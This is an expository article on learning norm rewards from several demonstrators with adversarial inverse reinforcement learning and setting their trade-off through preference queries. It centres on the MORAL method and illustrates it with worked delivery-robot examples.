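# Learning Norms from Several Demonstrators and Choosing the Trade-off with Preference Queries

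## The problem and its basic concepts

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by giving it a number called the reward after each action. The agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Somebody has to write the reward, and it usually leaves out some of the behaviour that people around the agent expect. These people also disagree about what they expect. One family of methods addresses both problems by learning a separate reward from each person or group whose behaviour shows a norm, then using people's choices between pairs of behaviours to decide how much weight each reward gets.

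Suppose a delivery robot earns one point for each package it delivers. This hand-written reward for the job is its task reward. With only this reward, the robot drives past a passer-by who has fallen over, because stopping takes time and earns nothing. Two groups of residents then control the robot for a few afternoons. One group delivers hardly anything and stops for everyone who needs help. The other ignores passers-by and cleans dirty floor tiles. Each group is a demonstrator, and each run it records, a sequence of states and actions, is a trajectory. The robot's shift has a fixed length, so cleaning leaves less time for helping and delivering.

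The robot's designers can try to learn from the recordings what each group values. The result is a norm reward for each group, one for helping and one for cleaning. Somebody still has to choose how much each value should count, because the recordings don't settle it. The helpers' recordings show that they stop for people, but not how many packages helping a passer-by is worth, let alone how far the helpers should prevail over the cleaners.

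Engineers often merge the two questions by writing a single reward, training the agent and adjusting the numbers until its behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues call this a semi-blind process in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021). Their example is a water reservoir that has to produce power, irrigate fields and avoid floods. Doubling the reward for power won't necessarily double the power produced. The engineer also has to guess at a trade-off that is someone else's to make, in this case a government's. Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of how to control the engagement of a wet clutch. The first used a single combined reward and got acceptable results. The later one compared several ways of combining the objectives and found better policies.

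### Rewards as vectors

The alternative is to keep the rewards apart for as long as possible. The formal setting is a decision process with a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution over starting states, and a reward $\mathbf{r}(s,a)$ that is a list of $m$ numbers instead of one. For the robot, $m = 3$: the task reward and the two norm rewards. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return vector is the reward it collects on average over an episode, component by component:

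$$\mathbf{J}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{r}(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$ and one point per package, person or tile, the entries of the robot's return vector are average counts per shift.

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every component of the return and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, so improving on one of them in one component always means doing worse in another. Each component has a non-negative weight, and a policy's score is the weighted sum $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{J}(\pi)$. The table gives four invented policies for the robot and their scores under three sets of weights.

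| Policy | Packages | People helped | Tiles cleaned | Score at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | Score at (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | Score at (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 10 | 1 | 1 | **6.4** | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Helper | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 4.6 | **6.0** |
| All-rounder | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.6 | **5.4** | 5.2 |
| Dawdler | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.4 |

The all-rounder dominates the dawdler because it delivers one more package, helps one more person and cleans as many tiles. Discarding the dawdler therefore requires no judgement about how much helping is worth. None of the other three policies dominates another, so the choice among them depends on the weights. Weights that favour packages select the courier, weights that favour helping select the helper, and the more even set in the middle selects the all-rounder.

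The convex coverage set contains the policies on the Pareto front that are optimal for some choice of weights. *MORAL* (Peschl et al., 2022) defines it as the members $\pi$ of the front for which a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ exists such that $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{J}(\pi)\ge\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{J}(\pi')$ for every other member $\pi'$. The courier, the helper and the all-rounder all belong to it. A Pareto front can also contain policies that are not optimal for any weights, but researchers often accept losing them because fixing the weights turns the reward vector into a single reward that any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise.

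The robot's behavior does not change smoothly with the weights. Let the task reward have weight $w$ and split the rest equally between the two norms. The courier then scores $1+9w$ and the all-rounder $5+w$, and the two lines cross at $w=0.5$. Raising $w$ from 0.49 to 0.51 takes the robot from six packages a shift to ten, while raising it from 0.51 to 0.9 changes nothing. The units matter just as much. If the learned reward for helping gave ten points per person instead of one, the weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) would select the helper, with a score of 18.8, instead of the courier, with 8.2. An engineer who writes every reward by hand can keep track of the units, but this is much harder when an algorithm learns the rewards.

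### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning is the inference of a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. The problem has no unique answer. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's, and so do many less trivial rewards. The usual remedy is the maximum-entropy model, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It treats the demonstrator as someone who tends towards high-reward trajectories without always picking the best one:

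$$p_\theta(\tau)\;\propto\;\mu_0(s_0)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\exp\big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, $\mu_0$ is the distribution over starting states, and $r_\theta$ is a reward function with adjustable parameters $\theta$. When actions have deterministic outcomes, one more unit of total reward makes a trajectory $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely. Learning finds the $\theta$ that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. This raises the reward along those trajectories and lowers it along others that the current reward makes likely.

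In the simplest case, the robot has two possible trajectories, stopping for a passer-by or driving on. If the helpers stop in nine recordings out of ten, the best-fitting rewards differ by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the fit, so the data determine only the difference between them. If the helpers stop in all ten recordings, a larger difference always fits better, so no finite value is best. A small and perfectly consistent set of demonstrations therefore shows the direction of the norm but not its size.

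In a realistic environment the calculation requires a sum over every possible trajectory, which is out of reach. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, avoids the sum. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train two things in turn: a policy $\pi$ that tries to behave like the demonstrator, and a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a given action in a given state came from the demonstrator or from the policy. The discriminator has a prescribed form,

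$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

in which a neural network supplies $f$ and the policy supplies $\pi(a\mid s)$. Each round has three steps. The policy acts and produces fresh trajectories. The discriminator learns, by logistic regression, to separate these from the demonstrations. The policy then improves itself on the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which the formula reduces to $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$.

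Suppose somebody has fallen over and the action "stop and help" has $f=-0.5$ in that state, so that $\exp f\approx 0.61$. If the policy stops only 10% of the time, then $D\approx 0.61/0.71\approx 0.86$, so the action looks like a demonstrator's and the policy earns a reward of about 1.8. As the policy stops more often, the reward shrinks. It reaches zero when the probability of stopping is 0.61, where $D$ equals one half and the discriminator can no longer distinguish the policy's action from a demonstrator's. The function $f$ remains and serves as the norm reward. An earlier adversarial method for imitating behaviour lacked this structure, so its discriminator ended up at one half everywhere and left no usable reward.

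At the optimum of this basic version, however, $f$ equals the advantage function of the demonstrator's policy, which measures how much better each action is than the policy's average in that state. The advantage depends on how the training environment works as well as on what the demonstrator wants. More generally, adding a term $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to a reward, for any function $\Phi$ of the state, leaves the best policy unchanged, so we cannot tell from demonstrations whether such a term is present. The term can do harm if the environment changes. Fu and colleagues therefore split the network into $f=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$, so that $h$ can account for the added term. They prove that $g$ then recovers the true reward up to a constant, provided that each action in a given state always has the same outcome, the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment meets a technical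 condition on how its states connect.

AIRL needs few demonstrations to copy a behaviour but many more to learn a reward whose scale is consistent between training runs. Peschl (2021), in *Aligning AI with Human Norms*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, trained it on 10, 50, 500 and 2,000 demonstrations of an agent rescuing six workers from a small simulated warehouse. All four sets led to policies that rescued nearly all the workers. With 10 or 50 demonstrations, however, the discriminator memorised the recordings and kept classifying the agent's behaviour as fake. Smaller sets produced rewards of larger absolute size, and with small sets this size also varied widely between training runs on the same data.

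### Learning from comparisons

Demonstrations are one source of information about what people want. A comparison query is another: it shows a person, the respondent, two trajectories and asks which is better. The standard account of the answers is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option rises with its advantage in total reward. If $\mathbf{r}(\tau)$ is the reward vector summed over trajectory $\tau$, then

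$$p(\tau_i\succ\tau_j\mid\mathbf{w})=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(\tau_i))}{\exp(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(\tau_i))+\exp(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(\tau_j))}$$

Suppose the respondent sees one shift with the all-rounder's totals and one with the courier's. Under the weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) the scores are 5.4 and 4.6, and the model gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.8})\approx 0.69$ that the respondent prefers the all-rounder's shift. Under (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) the scores are 5.6 and 6.4, and the probability falls to 0.31. Picking the all-rounder's shift is therefore evidence for the first set of weights over the second, because that choice is a little over twice as likely under the first.

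The units of the rewards also matter here. If all the rewards are multiplied by ten, the gap of 0.8 becomes 8 and the first probability rises to 0.9997. Under the model, the respondent then almost never makes a mistake, so one careless answer can rule out the correct weights.

### Earlier methods and the hand-set balance

Researchers added learned norms to task rewards before they asked people how to balance the two. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2017) assumed that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing, so recordings of everyday behaviour can teach norms even if nobody in them performs the agent's task. They estimated a "human policy" from such recordings and used it to add a shaping term to the task reward. The term is a penalty when the agent favours an action that people almost never take, and a bonus when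 it neglects an action that people nearly always take. Both are scaled by how far the agent's policy diverges from the human one and by factors that the designer picks.

In one test of ethics shaping, an agent crossed a 10-by-10 room to fetch milk. Sixteen babies lay in the way, five of them crying, and the task reward did not depend on how the agent treated them. The agent learned to avoid the quiet babies and comfort the crying ones. It comforted more of them than the simulated random walkers used as human data did, though these followed the same two rules 95% of the time. The method cannot represent disagreement because it pools everyone into a single human policy. If half of the people stop for a stranger and half walk on, neither action is rare enough for a penalty or common enough for a bonus, so the shaping term is zero.

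Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, used separate policies for the norm and the task. Their agent played Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player collects dots and can, for short periods, eat the ghosts for extra points. The norm was not to eat the ghosts. One policy maximised the game score. The other was learned by inverse reinforcement learning from 100 demonstrations by a scripted player that avoided eating ghosts and made a random move 3% of the time. On its own, the score-maximising policy averaged 1,676 points, and the norm policy averaged 1,269 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. At every step, an "orchestrator" picked one of the two policies, having learned which earns the most reward in which situation. At moderate settings, it used the norm policy only while there were ghosts to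 eat and the score-maximising policy the rest of the time. An observer could see which policy was choosing the move at each moment.

The orchestrator learned from a mixture of the two rewards, weighted $\lambda$ for the norm and $1-\lambda$ for the game, and a user had to supply $\lambda$. The agent ate many ghosts when $\lambda$ was at most 0.215 and almost none when it was above 0.22. This is the same kind of jump as the robot's at $w=0.5$, and a user could not have told from $\lambda$ alone where it would occur. The learned norm reward gives little guidance either, because it makes eating a ghost about four times as bad as losing the game, whereas the reward behind the scripted demonstrations made it at most twice as bad.

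The general design is still in use. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) describes most work of this kind as maximising a nonmoral reward under ethical constraints, and includes the Pac-Man agent among its examples. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes an orchestrator that selects or blends several ethical policies, such as one that follows explicit rules and one that maximises total welfare. It leaves open whether such agents can avoid reducing all ethical guidance to a single number.

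The direct forerunner of the preference-query approach is Peschl's two-page conference abstract, *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021). Peschl replaced the hand-made features of the earlier work with AIRL and trained one policy on a mix of two rewards, giving the norm reward a weight of $\lambda$ and the task reward a weight of $1-\lambda$. In a burning warehouse, the agent earned its task reward by staying on one tile, which stood for something like operating a fire extinguisher. Ten demonstrations showed it how to pick up lost workers, without regard to the tile. Peschl tried several values of $\lambda$, and at $\lambda=0.1$ the agent rescued the workers and spent its remaining time on the tile. He assumed that the demonstrated norms were consistent with each other and left conflicting ones to later work.

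In his thesis, he repeated the exercise in a similar warehouse, this time with $\lambda$ on the task reward. A value of about 0.2 worked. At 0.15 or below, the agent spent much less time on its task, and at 0.25 or above it no longer rescued everyone. The norm reward therefore needed a weight of about 0.1 in one warehouse and about 0.8 in the other. The warehouses differ in their details, and the rewards presumably differ in scale. This makes $\lambda$ hard to choose, because the effect of a weight depends on the scale of the learned reward, which nobody set. Peschl pointed out that a slight change in the demonstrations can change that scale and make an earlier search for $\lambda$ useless.

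The number of training runs needed to search by hand also grows quickly with the number of rewards. In steps of 0.05, about as coarse as that working range allows, there are 21 ways to divide the weight between two rewards, 231 between three and 1,771 between four, and each one takes a full training run. Noothigattu and colleagues had already named learning $\lambda$ instead of setting it, and treating different users' demonstrations separately, as future work. MORAL, the 2022 method that grew out of Peschl's thesis, sets the weights from people's answers to questions such as which of two shifts of the delivery robot was better. People can answer such a question by watching the two shifts, but they cannot be expected to know what a weight of 0.2 on a neural network's output amounts to.

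## Learning a reward from each demonstrator and letting one person set the weights

Peschl and colleagues intend MORAL (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning) to produce an agent that follows the norms its demonstrators share and that people can adjust where the demonstrators disagree. Suppose both groups of residents in the delivery example steer the robot around the vases along its route. Both sets of recordings then show how to treat the vases, so nobody has to ask about them. The queries can be limited to how to divide a shift between people and tiles, which the groups disagree about.

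This saves queries, which matters because a single comparison conveys very little. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call learning from comparisons very inefficient because it tries to recover a continuous function of many dimensions from binary answers. An answer can at best halve the number of remaining candidates. There are 231 ways to divide the weight between three rewards in steps of 0.05, so finding the right one takes at least eight answers, which is manageable. A neural network that computes a reward from raw observations has far more than three unknowns. Recordings provide more information about those, and Peschl argues in his thesis that people generally keep to norms in daily life even when they could not explicitly demonstrate the values behind them.

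Because so few unknowns remain, the algorithm can also keep a full probability distribution over the weights and use it to choose its queries. Peschl explains that the same calculation is intractable for all the parameters of a neural network.

The method keeps the task reward alongside the learned rewards because an agent that only imitates people rarely finds a solution those people would not have thought of. Peschl's example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. He thinks inverse reinforcement learning alone would be unlikely to produce such a move, whereas an agent with an explicit reward for winning can discover it.

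### From recordings to a reward vector

Each recording carries a label that identifies its demonstrator. MORAL runs AIRL once per demonstrator, using only that demonstrator's recordings. Run $i$ returns a reward network $f_i$ and an imitation policy $\pi_i$, which behaves roughly as the demonstrator does. With $k$ demonstrators and a task reward $r_0$, the full reward is the vector

$$\mathbf{r}(s,a)=\big(r_0(s,a),\,f_1(s,a),\,\dots,\,f_k(s,a)\big)$$

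The reward networks are fixed after this stage, so later answers to preference queries can't correct a badly learned norm. Peschl considers relying on AIRL the method's main drawback, because AIRL needs a lot of simulated experience and often produces a poorly shaped reward.

The learned rewards can also differ enormously in scale. MORAL therefore divides each one by the return that its own imitation policy collects:

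$$f_i \;\leftarrow\; \frac{f_i}{|J_i(\pi_i)|}$$

Here $J_i(\pi_i)$ is the average total of $f_i$ over an episode in which the agent follows $\pi_i$. AIRL has to run this policy anyway, so the estimate requires no extra runs. After the division, each imitation policy earns a return of 1 or −1 on its own reward.

Normalisation matters because the Bradley-Terry model uses the difference in reward between two options to calculate how likely a respondent is to pick each one. Suppose the helpers' imitation policy earns 80 raw points per shift and the cleaners' earns 4. A respondent compares two shifts that deliver the same number of packages. Shift A is 20 points better on helping, and shift B is 1 point better on cleaning. If helping and cleaning each have a weight of 0.3, A leads by 5.7, and the model gives a probability of only 0.003 that the respondent picks B. If the respondent does pick B,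 that answer makes these weights about 150 times less likely relative to weights under which the shifts tie. After normalisation, A is better by 20/80 on helping and B by 1/4 on cleaning. These differences are equal, so the shifts tie under equal weights, and picking B no longer counts heavily against those weights.

Without this step, according to Peschl, the algorithm can ask about the same pair repeatedly early in training, making the probability of some weights so small that the sampling procedure ignores them from then on. This is a problem because early answers may be noisy or unrepresentative of what the respondent wants.

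Bounding the rewards and weights also slows learning. If two trajectories differ by at most 1 on each of three normalised rewards, and the weight vector has length at most 1, their scores differ by at most $\sqrt{3}\approx1.73$. No answer can then have a probability above 0.85, so a single reply has little effect on the learned weights, whether it is careless or careful. Peschl suggests multiplying all the rewards by an adjustable constant if the updates are too weak or too strong.

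Normalisation does not make the learned rewards fully comparable, because it divides by a total while the comparisons depend only on differences between totals. For example, suppose a reward gives two 50-step shifts 10 and 8 points, and the imitation policy averages 10. The normalised gap is 0.2. Adding 0.2 points to every step leaves all preferences between shifts of equal length unchanged, but the totals become 20 and 18, the divisor becomes 20 and the gap shrinks to 0.1. Even under the favourable conditions of Fu and colleagues' proof, AIRL recovers a reward only up to a constant of this kind. The problem would be worse if the imitation policy's average return were near zero, because dividing by it would greatly inflate the reward. The respondent's answers can offset some of this by shifting the weights. The task reward has no imitation policy, so it cannot be normalised this way and keeps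 the scale its designer chose.

### The loop that learns the weights

Before the first query, MORAL needs a prior, a probability distribution that describes what it assumes about the weights. Peschl and colleagues use a uniform distribution over all non-negative weight vectors with

$$\|\mathbf{w}\|=\sqrt{w_0^2+w_1^2+\dots+w_k^2}\le 1$$

For three rewards, these vectors fill one eighth of a ball, and their average is 0.375 in each component. The robot therefore starts with equal weights on packages, helping and cleaning. A designer who believes that one of them should get the most weight can use a different prior. Requiring non-negative weights assumes that every component is desirable. Peschl notes that one can drop this requirement where the assumption is false.

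The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. It computes the average weight vector $\bar{\mathbf{w}}$ under its current distribution and combines the rewards into the single reward $\bar{\mathbf{w}}\cdot\mathbf{r}(s,a)$.
2. It trains the agent on this reward for a fixed number of steps. The training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy. Along the way, MORAL looks for a pair of trajectories worth asking about.
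3. It shows the best pair to the respondent, who picks one of the two.
4. It updates the distribution over weights and returns to the first step.

Training continues with the same policy after each answer. A single run thus searches for the weights and trains the final agent at once.

The update in the fourth step uses Bayes' rule. After answers $q_1,\dots,q_n$, the distribution over weights, now called the posterior, is

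$$p(\mathbf{w}\mid q_1,\dots,q_n)\;\propto\;p(\mathbf{w})\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(q_t\mid\mathbf{w})$$

The right-hand side is easy to calculate for any one weight vector, but summing it over all of them is hard. Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids the sum by moving through the space of weights so that it visits each region in proportion to its probability. MORAL uses the Metropolis-Hastings version, which proposes a new vector $\mathbf{w}'$ by adding random noise to the current vector $\mathbf{w}$. If $\mathbf{w}'$ has the higher posterior probability, the chain moves there. Otherwise, it moves with probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old, and stays at $\mathbf{w}$ if it doesn't move.

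Suppose the respondent has answered one query, preferring the all-rounder's shift to the courier's. The chain always accepts a proposed move from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), because the answer is more likely under the second vector. It accepts the reverse move with probability $0.31/0.69\approx0.45$. It rejects proposals with a negative weight or a length above 1, because they have zero probability under the prior. The average of the visited vectors approximates $\bar{\mathbf{w}}$.

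For the sampling, Peschl and colleagues replace the Bradley-Terry formula with a simpler one:

$$\tilde p(\tau_i\succ\tau_j\mid\mathbf{w})=\min\big(1,\exp(\mathbf{w}\cdot\Delta_{ij})\big),\qquad \Delta_{ij}=\mathbf{r}(\tau_i)-\mathbf{r}(\tau_j)$$

The simpler formula gives the value 1 to every weight vector that agrees with an answer, and the value falls exponentially for vectors that disagree with it. The zero vector always gets 1, so a chain that starts there is sure to start at a peak. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a long vector that agrees with the respondent fits consistent answers better than a short one pointing the same way. Under the simpler formula, both fit equally well, so consistent answers show the direction of the weights but not their size.

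### Choosing the pair to show

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, developed the rule that MORAL uses to select its queries. They tested it on simulated driving and then with real people. The rule looks for the pair whose answer will remove the most probability from the distribution over weights, whichever answer the respondent gives:

$$\max_{(\tau_i,\tau_j)}\;\min\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\big[1-p(\tau_i\succ\tau_j\mid\mathbf{w})\big],\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\big[1-p(\tau_j\succ\tau_i\mid\mathbf{w})\big]\Big)$$

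Each expectation is an average over the current distribution. The first is the share of probability, or volume, that the answer "$\tau_i$ is better" removes before the remainder is rescaled to one, and the second is the share that the opposite answer removes. In the worst case, the query removes the smaller share. The two shares add up to one, so the best possible score is 0.5.

Suppose only two weight vectors remain, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and they are equally probable. The table compares two possible queries about the robot's shifts.

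| Query | Chance of picking the all-rounder at (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | Same at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | Removed if the respondent picks the all-rounder | Removed if the respondent picks the other | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-rounder or courier | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** |
| All-rounder or dawdler | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.68 | **0.32** |

The first query is the better choice because the two weight vectors predict opposite answers to it. Both predict that the respondent will prefer the all-rounder to the dawdler, so asking the respondent to compare those two would hardly help tell the vectors apart.

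If the respondent then picks the all-rounder over the courier, the probability of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) rises from 0.5 to 0.69, and the average weights move from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) to about (0.46, 0.27, 0.27). The courier and the all-rounder tied at 5.5 points under the old average, but the all-rounder leads by 5.46 to 5.16 under the new one, so training the robot with PPO now favours the all-rounder's way of working.

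One weakness of the rule is that, with the Bradley-Terry model, even two identical shifts would score 0.5. Another is that queries chosen only to reduce uncertainty can be very hard for people to answer, which is the main problem *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) addresses.

MORAL applies the rule only to trajectories that PPO produces during training, because searching every possible pair would take too long and the trajectories that the environment allows are not known in advance. At each policy update, it draws a random pair from the latest batch, calculates the pair's score and keeps the pair if its score is the highest since the last query. Peschl expects this sampling to find some informative pairs because PPO needs so many trajectories anyway.

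Both trajectories in a pair come from the same version of the policy, so they differ only by chance, such as through a random starting layout or a random choice of action. If the robot has settled into the courier's routine, no query can include a shift in which it helps eight people, and the respondent has no way to ask for one. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that queries of this kind can lead to a solution that is only locally optimal, and they reward the agent for keeping some randomness in its behaviour to reduce the risk. Peschl expects a second policy, used only to generate informative pairs, to give better results in worlds where norm-relevant events are rare.

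### The policy as a compromise between demonstrators

The bonus for randomness also gives MORAL a neat mathematical interpretation. For fixed weights, the agent looks for the policy

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(s_t,a_t)-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The second term is larger when the policy spreads its choices over several actions. Its average over an episode, $H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[-\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)]$, is the policy's entropy.

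Let $p_i(\tau)$ be the maximum-entropy distribution over trajectories that belongs to demonstrator $i$'s learned reward, and let $\pi(\tau)$ be the probability that the agent produces trajectory $\tau$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the agent's distribution is from the demonstrator's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_i)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\log\pi(\tau)-\log p_i(\tau)\big]$$

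It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows when the agent often does things that the demonstrator would rarely do.

Theorem 3.1 of Peschl and colleagues covers the case in which every reward comes from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, then

$$\pi^*=\arg\min_\pi\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_i)$$

The proof is short. Both $\log\pi(\tau)$ and $\log p_i(\tau)$ contain the same terms for the starting state and for the environment's transitions, and these cancel. What remains is

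$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_i)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-f_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\log Z_i$$

where $Z_i$ is the constant that makes the probabilities $p_i(\tau)$ add up to one. Multiplying by $w_i$ and summing over the demonstrators gives

$$\sum_i w_iD_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_i)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\sum_i w_i\log Z_i$$

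because the weights in front of $\log\pi$ sum to one. The last term does not depend on the policy. The rest is the agent's objective with its sign reversed, so minimising one maximises the other.

When actions have deterministic outcomes, the solution is a weighted geometric mean, in which $\pi^*(\tau)$ is proportional to $\prod_i p_i(\tau)^{w_i}$. Suppose the helpers stop for a fallen passer-by 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1) and the cleaners 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4). With equal weights, the agent's odds of stopping are $\sqrt{9\times0.25}=1.5$, so it stops 60% of the time. With weights of 0.8 for the helpers and 0.2 for the cleaners, it stops 81% of the time.

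The task reward doesn't come from a demonstrator, so adding it changes the interpretation. With weight $w_0$ on the task, the agent maximises

$$w_0\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_0(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_iD_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_i)+\Big(1-\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\Big)H(\pi)$$

up to a constant. The robot now tries to deliver packages but pays a penalty for departing from what the helpers or the cleaners would probably have done. Peschl and colleagues read the queries in this setting as a way to find the strength of each penalty. If all the weights including $w_0$ sum to one, the entropy bonus that remains has a coefficient of $w_0$, a detail that this reading leaves out.

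### Weights that do not sum to one

The theorem requires weights that sum to 1, but MORAL's prior only requires the weight vector to have length at most 1. With three rewards, the weights can sum to anything from 0 to about 1.73, and their sum averages 1.125 before the person answers any queries. With two rewards, it averages 0.85.

With $S$ as the sum of the weights and only learned rewards in the mix, the same derivation shows that the agent minimises

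$$\sum_i w_iD_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_i)-(1-S)\,H(\pi)$$

A sum below one therefore adds a bonus for randomness on top of the compromise. Halving the weights from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.1) keeps the balance between helpers and cleaners, but lowers the robot's chance of stopping from 81% to 68%. As $S$ approaches zero, that chance falls toward 50% and the demonstrators lose all influence. Conversely, a sum above one makes the agent more decisive than the theorem implies. The simplified formula in the sampling step makes this effect harder to control, because consistent answers do not determine the length of the weight vector.

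The theorem assumes that the coefficient in front of the entropy is 1, but Peschl and colleagues list a value of 0.25 in their experimental settings. For a general coefficient $\alpha$, the theorem holds only if the weights sum to $\alpha$. If this 0.25 is $\alpha$, weights of (0.8, 0.2) make the robot stop 99.7% of the time instead of 81%.

Normalisation also changes the distribution $p_i$, because it divides $f_i$ by the imitation policy's return. Demonstrator $i$'s original distribution then enters the geometric mean with the exponent $w_i/(\alpha|J_i(\pi_i)|)$ instead of $w_i$. If both imitation policies had raw returns of 4, normalisation would cancel the effect of $\alpha=0.25$. If both had returns of 80, the robot would stop only 52% of the time.

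The theorem is therefore best read as explaining why adding learned rewards amounts to a compromise between demonstrators, not as predicting how often a trained MORAL agent will follow each of them. Because the respondent judges actual behaviour, the answers can correct the balance between demonstrators even when the scales are wrong, but they affect the agent's randomness much less. Dividing the average weights by their sum before each round of training would remove one source of mismatch, though the coefficient and the normalisation would still need attention.

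### Pareto-optimal for the learned rewards

Peschl and colleagues describe the policy that MORAL approximates as Pareto-optimal. This holds if every weight is positive, because a policy that dominated the one with the highest weighted sum of rewards would have an even higher sum, which is impossible. A real agent only comes close because of the entropy bonus and imperfect training.

The components in this argument are the task reward and the learned networks. Suppose every recording of helping begins with the robot driving up to someone, and AIRL assigns part of the reward to driving up. One policy helps five people per shift. Another helps four but drives up to many more, and the two deliver and clean equally well. The second can score higher on the learned reward for helping, and MORAL would then prefer it even though it helps fewer people. Peschl likewise writes that the solutions are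 Pareto-optimal in the space of partly learned rewards, where errors can accumulate.

Peschl also presents MORAL as a practical version of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. In the form he uses, a policy is Pareto-optimal for all demonstrators exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. This requires that the Pareto front be convex, so that weighted sums can reach all of it, and that the demonstrators have similar beliefs about how the world works. The theorem would then justify using a weighted sum, but not choosing one set of weights over another.

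### One respondent for all demonstrators

In MORAL, the helpers and the cleaners both contribute recordings, but only one person answers the queries that set the weights. If that person is a helper who doesn't care about dirty tiles, the weight on cleaning can shrink almost to zero, and the cleaners' recordings will then hardly affect what the robot does.

Peschl concedes that some expert or voting mechanism always has to decide on the final weights. MORAL has no such mechanism, and letting several people answer the same series of queries would not provide one, because the update treats all answers as coming from one person with one set of weights. If a helper prefers the all-rounder's shift to the courier's and somebody else prefers the courier's, the best-fitting weights are those under which the two shifts tie, so the algorithm would treat two people who firmly disagree as one person who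 is indifferent. In the example, the shifts tie at a weight of 0.5 on packages if the norms share the rest equally.

Peschl and colleagues answer that MORAL deliberately leaves the choice of values to people. They do not think a technical method can settle on its own which values an agent should have, and they see MORAL as a tool for learning and balancing conflicting values without building one answer into the algorithm. This is a reasonable limit on what an algorithm should decide, but it does not resolve the demonstrators' complaint, because "people" here means whoever answers the queries. Whoever deploys the robot still has to choose that person, or set up a fair procedure for agreeing on answers, before MORAL can start.

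The demonstrations do restrict what a respondent can achieve. With non-negative weights, the respondent can ignore a norm but cannot reverse it. Peschl argues that this protects against malicious answers, since it is harder to make the agent break a principle that all or most demonstrators follow. He supports this with a second theorem, which also applies only to learned rewards. If every demonstrator's distribution gives sufficiently low probability to a set of undesirable trajectories, the agent's distribution does too, whatever the weights.

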